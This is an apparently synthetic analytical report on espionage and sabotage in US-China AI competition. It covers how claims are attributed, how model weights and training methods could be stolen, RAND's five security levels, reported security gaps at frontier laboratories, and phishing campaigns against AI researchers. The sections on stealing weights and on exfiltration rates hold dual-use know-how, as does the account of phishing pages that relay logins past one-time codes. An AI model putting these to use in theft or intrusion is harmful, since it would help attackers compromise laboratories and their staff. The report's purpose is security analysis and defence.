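# Cyberattacks and the targeting of AI researchers in state competition over artificial intelligence

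## What states compete over, and how to judge claims about secret operations

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military power, and the United States and China in particular measure their progress against each other's. Most of this competition is open. Companies train better models, governments support research and power supply, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. But states can also compete in secret. A state can steal a rival's models and methods or poach its staff to advance its own work, or it can damage the rival's work or remove its experts to slow it down. Accusations of this are now common, and the evidence for them ranges from criminal convictions to rumour.

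How far a government will go to get ahead in AI depends partly on what it expects AI to become. If AI is one more important industry, a stolen secret is worth roughly what it saves in research costs. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think the first state to reach it would gain a lasting advantage in power. On that view, a lead of a few months could justify very large risks.

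### What an AI programme needs

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models the competition as one over supplies of AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers, which each state tries to increase at home and may try to reduce abroad. It leaves out better training methods to keep the model compact, but this report includes them because they are among the easiest things to steal.

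Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. Attackers can destroy chips and smugglers can carry them across borders, but nobody can copy a chip like a file. Attackers can also destroy power plants and transmission lines, but they can't steal them. Thieves can copy data and leave the originals in place. They can also copy algorithms, the methods and code for training, which people can carry in their heads as well. Skilled people can leave the country and take tacit knowledge with them. This is unwritten know-how gained from experience, such as a sense of which failing experiments deserve more time.

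Not all data are worth stealing. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American laboratories do their first round of training on much the same public internet. A growing share of progress comes from post-training, a later stage in which developers improve a model with specialised tasks and examples, which are harder to obtain.

A developer's compute, data and labour produce the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without having to train it, but does not learn from them how to make the next one. The most valuable weights are those of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

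Clancy and Naugle also stress that some inputs take much longer to build up than others. This matters for sabotage because damage to an input delays the rival by roughly the time it needs to replace what it lost, minus the time its reserves last.

### The United States and China at the end of 2026

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In November, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions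 are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and named export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reached a very different conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the top American model led by just 2.7% in March. That small lead is compatible with a lag of several months, since two models can score almost the same even if one came out much later. The lag is the more useful measure here because it shows how much time a theft could save. It may slightly understate the American lead, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months on the grounds that American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for longer.

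The American advantage in compute is larger, and estimates of it vary because they count different things:

- Wang puts total US capacity at roughly seven times China's.
- ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare chip production and find that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will turn out roughly 25 times less total compute than the American company Nvidia.

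Much of China's supply also comes through channels that Washington can restrict. Nearly a quarter comes from remote access to computers and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures cited in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

China is far ahead in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. Qian doubts that this matters much while chips remain the bottleneck. Qian also cites research on talent, which found that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. But *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, citing the Stanford index, that the flow of experts into the United States has slowed sharply.

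These differences affect what each side could want from secret operations. Chinese laboratories have more to gain by copying. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances, whether through published research, second-hand data sets, theft or distillation (training one model on another's answers). American agencies have less to copy, especially since Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the strongest open model at cyber tasks is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which American agencies have no need to steal. They still have reason to spy, if only to learn how far China has got. Either side could also have reason for sabotage, the United States to keep its lead and China to stop that lead from becoming permanent.

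### Gain and denial

In this report, espionage means secretly obtaining, on behalf of a state, information that its holder protects. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, corrupting or delaying a rival's project. Coercion means using threats or pressure to make a state or person act against their wishes. Targeted killing means a state deliberately killing a chosen individual.

Most cases can be sorted by whether the state wants to gain something for itself or deny something to its rival, and by whether the target is a system or a person.

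| | Object: a system | Object: a person |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: gain | Hacking a laboratory to copy weights or code; distillation | Recruiting an insider; pressing a researcher for secrets |
| Aim: deny | Corrupting a training run; wrecking a data centre | Killing or detaining a researcher; frightening one into quitting |

Coercion appears in both rows because a threat can force someone to reveal a secret or to stop working. Threats can also be aimed at a whole government, as when a state threatens sabotage to deter another.

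Suppose a laboratory in one country hires away the chief scientist of a laboratory in another. The object is a person, but the aim is harder to determine, because the hire both brings in knowledge and takes it away from the rival. The new employer was after the gain if it would have paid as much for a scientist whose old laboratory lost nothing, and after the denial if it would have paid the same scientist to retire. Outsiders rarely learn what it would have done. The old laboratory's loss depends on how many others share the scientist's tacit knowledge. It loses very little if ten colleagues know the same things, and perhaps a year's work if nobody does. So gain and denial are better treated as quantities, and one act can contain some of each.

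Hiring a scientist is also usually lawful. It becomes espionage if the scientist secretly brings along protected information on behalf of a state.

### Orders, toleration and private enterprise

A state may order an operation, or tolerate one by knowing of it and doing nothing. A company may also steal from a competitor for its own profit, with no government involved. The proper response to the same theft depends on who was behind it. A lawsuit may deal with a company that steals, while a theft ordered by a ministry is a matter between governments.

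Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, uses an invented case to show how hard it is to establish who is responsible for an attack. An attack on a US defence computer comes from a machine in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. A Chinese citizen in Greece, who belongs to a Russian crime group, controls the machine. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the American facility but never mentioned hacking. Lin treats identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible as separate findings, each with its own uncertainty. Naming the responsible party takes legal and political judgement as well as facts. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, warns against assuming too readily that a state sponsors such hackers, and concludes that states are likely to do so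 under much narrower conditions than people commonly suppose.

### A scale of evidence

Claims about secret operations differ so much in quality that they need grading. From strongest to weakest, the grades are:

1. Court conviction. A court has tested the evidence against a defence.
2. Government attribution with published evidence. This includes indictments, which set out alleged facts that no defence has yet challenged.
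3. Attribution by a security firm. Such firms often publish technical traces that others can check, though they also sell protection and seldom know who gave the orders. A company that publishes comparable detail about an attack on itself belongs here too.
4. Accusation without evidence, whoever makes it.
5. Speculation from motive or coincidence.

The grade depends on what evidence the accuser shows. On 7 October 2016 two US agencies announced that the intelligence community was confident Russia was responsible for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the statement provided no evidence. On its own, it gets grade 4, lower than what private security firms had already said in public. Governments can have good reasons to withhold proof, since it may expose an informant or an intercepted line, but readers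 abroad cannot tell whether the undisclosed evidence is sound or the accuser is bluffing. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues, is a joint volume of the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It has a chapter on poorly substantiated accusations and another on a Chinese perspective on public attribution.

Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments attribute cyber operations through political statements, technical reports, criminal law and sanctions. The amount of detail in an accusation depends partly on which of these a government uses. A foreign ministry can make an accusation in one paragraph, whereas prosecutors normally have to specify dates and acts.

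Even the top grade is biased, because courts mostly convict people whom the police can arrest. Insiders living in the country they stole from are therefore more likely to be convicted than the foreign officers who directed them. A conviction may also show what the defendant did without showing whether a state asked for it.

### How investigators name a culprit, and how they go wrong

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose orders. Investigators begin by comparing the code of the malware, the hostile software left on the victim's machines, with earlier samples. They also look at infrastructure, such as the internet addresses and domain names the attackers used, and then ask whose interests the choice of targets would serve. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, give examples of each. Analysts tied the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures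 to North Korea through malware and addresses familiar from earlier North Korean campaigns. People commonly believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, largely because of its target. Investigators also draw on informants and on the attackers' working hours, language traces and mistakes. Lin adds that a government may already have sensors in a likely attacker's networks, as the US reportedly did before the Sony attack.

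Each of these clues can mislead. Different groups share tools, and attackers plant false flags. The WhisperGate operation of January 2022, which hit Ukrainian government bodies, came with messages meant to look like the work of Polish hackers. Analysts still agreed that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but several named the wrong unit. The security firm ESET attributed the operation, with varying confidence, to the unit known as Sandworm, as did Adamov and Carlsson in earlier work. In September 2024 a US indictment charged officers of a different unit, 29155. Adamov and Carlsson later ran eight standard machine-learning classifiers on the technical traces. Five attributed the operation to Sandworm and three to the group that belongs to Unit 29155. Two classifiers gave conflicting answers, each with about 92% confidence.

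*ARCANE* (2026) suggests that better software alone will not solve this problem. In a simulation of 18 months of attacks, its method tried to recognise returning attackers from technical traces. Confidence stayed around 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 required for a firm attribution, because skilled attackers looked too much alike. This was only a simulation, and real intelligence services also have informants and intercepts. Still, the result fits what Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, that investigators can often establish how an intruder got in but become less certain when they ask who was responsible and why.

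### Why the successful operations are missing

The public record over-represents operations that failed to stay hidden, because an operation becomes public only if the victim notices it, thinks it worth investigating, and someone discloses it. Theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and Lin observes that, apart from routine inspections, nobody investigates an intrusion that leaves no visible sign. Sabotage can also stay hidden if a planted fault looks like an ordinary bug. Even when victims notice something, Rid and Buchanan note that companies and even government agencies may decide against an expensive inquiry if they see no obvious damage. Kuehn (2023) writes that states in many cases choose neither to name a foreign culprit nor to prosecute. A company may stay silent out of concern for how its customers will react, and an intelligence service may do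 so to keep watching the intruder.

The public record probably also overrepresents operations by rivals of the countries that publish most. American prosecutors and Western security firms publish a lot, so a long list of Chinese and Russian cases and a short list of American ones is weak evidence about who carries out more operations.

How much weight to give a lack of public evidence depends on the type of operation. If a state had copied a frontier model's weights without leaving a trace, the public record would look the same as if no theft had happened, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A missile strike on a data centre would make the news within the hour, so a lack of reports is strong evidence that there was no strike. The killing of a well-known researcher would also be hard to hide, because it would leave a body, a police file and colleagues who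 ask questions, although a staged accident might deceive the police and colleagues for a while.

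## Stealing models and secrets by hacking

A state that hacks an AI laboratory can try to steal the weights of a finished model or the methods the laboratory uses to make its models. Stolen weights give the state a working model immediately. It would have to train its own model to use the methods, but they can improve every model it trains afterwards.

### What a thief gains from weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American research organisation, focuses on weights because they combine everything that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill) and the compute to run the model. An attacker might be able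 to work out the architecture from the weights.

Running a stolen model is cheap on a small scale. RAND put the cost in 2024 at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so 750 million words would cost less than $5,000. An intelligence service that wants a model to search for software flaws could easily afford that. Serving hundreds of millions of customers takes far more compute. Chinese laboratories are already short of compute, so a stolen American model would probably be more useful to them for a few secret tasks than as a product.

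A thief can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how the thief uses the model or block its access. The thief could even use the model's answers to train its own. This loss of control matters more as models become more capable. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery could try to reproduce the discovery.

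Someone who steals only a model's weights does not get the training code, the data, the record of failed experiments or the staff's tacit knowledge. Weights also become outdated quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone who had copied Anthropic's best released model that day would still have had a weaker model than the company was using internally.

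If a laboratory seven months behind its rival steals the rival's newest released model, the gap shrinks to the lead that the rival's internal models have over the released one, perhaps two months. But if the thief's own research goes no faster than before, it will still need seven months to build an equally good model by itself, and by then it will be seven months behind again.

The theft would have a more lasting effect if the stolen model sped up the thief's research. Anthropic evidently thinks its models can do this. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that significantly stronger new models wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on their successors. A thief wouldn't have to follow such a rule, although it would still need the chips to run many copies.

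### Why stolen methods can last longer

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year's progress in methods cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that stole a year's worth of methods could train models that would otherwise require about 28,000 chips.

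The thief would get this benefit in every later training run until the point when it would have discovered the methods itself or read about them. So one theft of methods should usually close a gap for longer than one theft of weights. But the thief has to make the methods work, which may take knowledge that nobody wrote down, and it still has to train the models. Even with every American method, China would have only about a seventh of the American compute, by Wang's estimate.

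A state that could steal each new model soon after its release would have less need for the methods used to build it. But it would have to copy a very large file out of the developer's network every time, and each attempt would give the defender another chance to detect the theft.

Methods are much easier to steal than model weights. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Many employees also need to know them to do their jobs, whereas few need to be able to copy the full weights.

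### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. Take an illustrative file of 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and compare it with 1 megabyte of research notes:

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes (illustrative) | about 4.4 hours | about 185 days |
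| Research notes, 1 megabyte | under a hundredth of a second | 8 seconds |

A thief could copy the model overnight on the fast connection. Copying it on the slow one would take half a year, which gives the developer time to notice, and the model may be out of date before the copy is complete.

Developers can set fairly tight limits on outgoing data because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so even a line of 1 megabit a second could carry 25 answers a second. A popular service needs far more capacity than that, and the extra traffic makes a theft easier to hide. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would also cut the time needed to copy them out from 185 days to 46. A limit on outgoing data therefore works best together with limits on who can read the weights. It does almost nothing to protect methods, as the bottom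 row of the table shows.

In May 2024 RAND listed several priorities for AI companies, such as keeping all copies of model weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It found that none of these measures was in wide use, though companies could adopt them all within a year. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its policy is that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel's summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report.

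### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from tricking employees to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attack a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of the largest such operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
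| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of operations on the largest scale, so whether a laboratory needs level 5 depends on how badly a state wants what the laboratory has. A government that expects superintelligence might well make a leading AI laboratory its top priority.

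RAND's experts also estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. They gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80%. The estimates are for an average technology company with only basic protection, so they probably overstate a state's chances against a laboratory that has invested in security. The experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what amateurs can.

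Some of the measures needed for level 5 were not yet feasible when RAND published the levels. Work on them continues, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centres.

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, so a laboratory can drop a level if attackers improve and its defences don't. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) warns that attackers who use AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If AI lets a gang of ten do what used to take a hundred specialists, stopping criminals will require some of the defences that RAND meant for stopping states.

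### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. By RAND's definitions, the two companies could probably stop most criminals but could not count on stopping a capable state.

The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the version of its story in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. That would be thin evidence alone, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, spoke on the record. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

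In its August risk report, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a security researcher gave a similar estimate, putting most frontier laboratories between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Because these assessments agree, the rating is probably about right.

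The companies did not dispute it in their responses, which the Greek news site Protothema summarises. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment, and that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security on which government and industry need to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

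A poor rating shows that a state could probably get in if it tried hard enough, but it doesn't show that any state has. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole either company's models.

### What tighter security costs a laboratory

Four days before the Financial Times report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

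According to Mathur, Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related projects, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

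Amodei put the American lead over China at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay is between 12% and 23% of the lead. Suppose a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead, and the delay does nothing except make theft less likely. The delay is then worth it if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 23 percentage points for a six-month lead, or 12 points for a 12-month lead.

This calculation is crude. Stealing weights closes the gap only temporarily, which makes the delay harder to justify. But the new defences will also protect later models, and some of the six weeks goes to alignment, which is valuable in itself.

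The delay may hurt Anthropic more against its American competitors, since these companies are often only a few months apart. A company that stops to improve its security bears the whole burden, while much of the benefit goes to the country. This is a reason to expect companies to spend too little on security if left to decide for themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

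Some security measures continue to hinder research after they are set up. In 2024, OpenAI began limiting discussion of new projects to approved staff. While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared offices. This makes it harder to steal a method, but also means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement.

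Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to grow steeply with the level of protection. The first two levels mostly consist of good practices that a careful company might already follow. At the top two, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. They think protecting methods will disrupt daily work more than protecting weights, because a company can lock weights on a few servers but its researchers have to use the methods all day. A laboratory could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

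Companies may be unable to implement some of these protections without government help. Rosen argues that they would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

### What intruders are known to have taken

The best-known breach of a frontier laboratory took place at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

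OpenAI later confirmed an incident and said it had dealt with it. So the breach is well established, but nobody has published evidence that a state was behind it. The hacker got discussions of methods, the kind of secret that is hardest to contain. The public would probably not have heard about the breach if insiders had not talked to a newspaper a year later.

In a more recent case at Anthropic, which also did not involve a state, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights or breached the core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks.

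In a June 2026 report, the American security firm CrowdStrike linked China to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026).

The figure covers technology companies of all kinds and doesn't separately measure intrusions at AI laboratories. It also includes intrusions in which the hackers stole nothing or wanted something else, such as access to the victim's customers. Neither eWeek nor The Washington Times (2026) gives the number of intrusions behind the percentage or the period it covers, so readers can't tell whether Chinese hacking of technology companies is rising. A separate CrowdStrike report found that China-linked activity across all sectors grew by 38% in 2025.

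CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in making them sound alarming. It said in its statement that Chinese hackers steal AI capabilities that "they cannot build fast enough on their own", but a count of intrusions can't establish motive. The company also sees mainly what happens on its customers' networks. It has few customers in China, so any American intrusions into Chinese companies would hardly appear in its totals. The report belongs in grade 3 as evidence that Chinese state hackers often target technology companies, and much lower as evidence that they are stealing frontier models.

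Chinese hackers clearly have the skill to try to steal AI models and secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists Chinese breaches of Microsoft and the US State Department. Hackers who can get into Microsoft can probably get into a younger AI company with less experience of defending itself.

### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

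As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared them with selected researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Nobody has shown that either leak involved hacking by a state.

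*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the strongest claim that such thefts have happened. Unnamed laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that states were "regularly" stealing leading models' weights. Harris and Harris themselves consider it almost certain that China has penetrated all the American frontier laboratories.

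The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, and insiders might well know of thefts that their employers kept quiet. But it does not say which models the thieves took, when, or how the insiders knew. It supports its concerns with public cases such as phishing emails to OpenAI staff, trade secrets taken by a former Google engineer and a stolen Microsoft encryption key. None of these cases involved the theft of frontier weights. One former OpenAI researcher who told the interviewers that China had probably penetrated the company also called parts of this account a guess. The claim about stolen weights gets grade 4.

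Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state hacking operations they knew about had never become public, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. It seems quite possible that some state has already copied a frontier model, but nobody outside the intelligence services can reliably estimate how likely that is.

### China's denials and its accusations against the United States

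The Chinese government routinely denies hacking foreign companies and says it opposes all cyberattacks. These denials are weak evidence, because a guilty government would say the same. Outsiders can learn equally little from American officials, who often decline to comment on their own operations.

China also presents itself as a victim, and there is good evidence that it has been one. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that describe how the NSA broke into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and to use the company's equipment to spy on its customers. This evidence is stronger than most accusers can offer because it comes from the agency's own internal documents. The US government says it does not steal trade secrets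 to help American companies, and the Huawei documents do not show that it did.

Chinese agencies have since made several detailed accusations of their own:

- In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security firm Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. They listed 41 hacking tools and said that 16 of them were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.
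- In January 2025, China's national cyber emergency team published reports on two intrusions that it blamed on US intelligence. The victims were an institute for advanced materials and a technology company working on energy and digital information.
- In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. A technical report listed 42 tools.

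All three belong in grade 2, though they are weaker than the best American indictments, which name individual officers and describe their acts in detail. The match with leaked tools is suggestive, but other hackers could also use those tools once they were public. The American security firm SentinelOne complained in 2024 that Chinese accusations rarely include the technical data outsiders need to check them. SentinelOne competes in the same market as CrowdStrike, so its judgement calls for similar caution.

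The three cases make it plausible that the United States hacks Chinese research bodies for intelligence, but none concerns an AI laboratory. The closest example is the attack on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, when its chatbot became the most popular free app in Apple's store. Chinese state media quoted a security firm as saying that the attacks came from internet addresses in the United States. That is very weak evidence that the US government was responsible, as Lin's example of the machine in Arkansas shows. The reported attacks were floods of traffic and attempts to guess passwords, and nobody has shown that the attackers stole anything.

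## Reaching secrets through the people who hold them

A state that can't break through an AI laboratory's defences can target employees who already have access. Employees open secret files as part of their jobs, so an intruder using an employee's account looks like someone doing ordinary work. Employees also have tacit knowledge that hackers can't get from a server.

Many AI researchers need wide access because they build on one another's code and results, but each additional person with access adds to the risk. Suppose each person who can read a document has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it to a rival, by mistake or on purpose, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 readers and about 63% with 1,000. Nobody knows the true figure per person, but a company that lets everyone read a document needs extremely reliable staff.

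Fast hiring makes secrets harder to protect. If a laboratory doubles its staff in a year, at least half its staff at the end of that year are new. Some work also goes to contractors, such as those who misused Anthropic's models. AI research has kept much of the open culture of universities. Researchers publish under their own names, put their email addresses online and answer questions from strangers. This is good for science, but it also helps a spy decide whom to write to and about what.

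### How an employee comes to give up a secret

A foreign ministry can obtain a laboratory's training code through people in several ways. A hacker may trick an employee with a fake email and take over the employee's account. An intelligence officer may recruit someone with money or an appeal to patriotism, or coerce someone by threatening their relatives. Or an employee may take the code to start a business, and the ministry may later get it as a customer, without having asked anyone to steal it.

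An insider is someone with legitimate access who uses it for an outside party. The deceived employee doesn't fit this definition, because the hacker uses the access. The other employees do, though they can have more than one motive. Someone who steals for profit may later accept a state's money, and the state can then threaten to expose the theft.

Each route calls for different defences. Better login technology stops many deceptions, but it doesn't stop an employee who logs in normally and then copies files. Restricting who can read which files helps against both recruits and profiteers. Coerced employees need a safe way to report the threat, and firing those who admit to being under pressure discourages others from coming forward. Coercion is probably the hardest route to detect, because the victim and the state both want to hide it. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that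 it is rare.

### Two phishing campaigns

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. The security firm Proofpoint has described phishing campaigns by two suspected Chinese groups against people who work on AI. Its *Security Brief* covers a group known as SweetSpecter, and *Hallucinating Credibility*, published around 1 October 2026, covers one that Proofpoint calls TA419.

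| | SweetSpecter | TA419 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February and July 2026 |
| Targets | Fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation | Fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations |
| Lure | A message about an AI tool, with a file attached | Invitations to join an AI policy committee, contribute to a Senate report or comment on military use of Claude |
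| Basis of attribution | Traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns | Malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets |
| Known result | OpenAI says the emails to its staff never reached company inboxes | One recipient recognised the fake; nothing public about the others |

Proofpoint did not name the AI organisation in 2024, but it was most likely OpenAI. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* lists OpenAI employees among the targets. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirms that the group sent phishing emails to the company's staff while using its models to research software flaws and write code. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*. Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI, partly because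 they asked for contact with "technical personnel".

TA419 was more patient. In February it posed as a senior Anthropic employee. In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then an economist. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the first emails contained no harmful links. Only people who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page passed the login on to Microsoft, so the hackers could get into the account even if the victim used a one-time code.

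One recipient, a former White House official, told Reuters that the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and realised that it came from an impostor, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*. Proofpoint has not disclosed whether the hackers got into anyone's account (Otto, 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*).

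Both attributions belong in grade 3, and the one from 2024 is weaker. Proofpoint said at the time that it had no other intelligence to support the language traces, and hackers who write Chinese may not work for the Chinese government. The firm knows TA419 better and has traced its campaigns back to at least April 2025. But it does not directly link the group to the Chinese government, which denies engaging in cyber espionage.

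Part of the case for attributing TA419 to China is that its targets match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. This reasoning is reasonable, but it means the same targets can't also serve as independent evidence of what those priorities are.

### Why a state would want policy plans

TA419 wrote to people who work on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. Most of them probably could not have supplied model weights or training code. Proofpoint thought this showed "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

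Policy plans can be very valuable to a country that gets much of its compute through channels Washington can restrict. A Chinese company that learned of a new rule two months early could buy chips or sign contracts before it took effect. Chinese negotiators would also like to know which controls Washington might give up.

Policy experts are probably easier to deceive than laboratory staff, because think tanks tend to have less money for security and their experts are used to invitations from strangers. A hacker could then use an expert's stolen account to deceive officials or AI researchers, since the messages would come from a real colleague's address.

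All this looks more like ordinary political espionage than anything specific to AI. Proofpoint's analyst Mark Kelly sees the interest in AI policy as an extension of the group's existing work on defence, energy and foreign policy. In 2025 suspected Chinese hackers used a similar trick on people involved in US-China trade talks, impersonating the chair of the House committee on China, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

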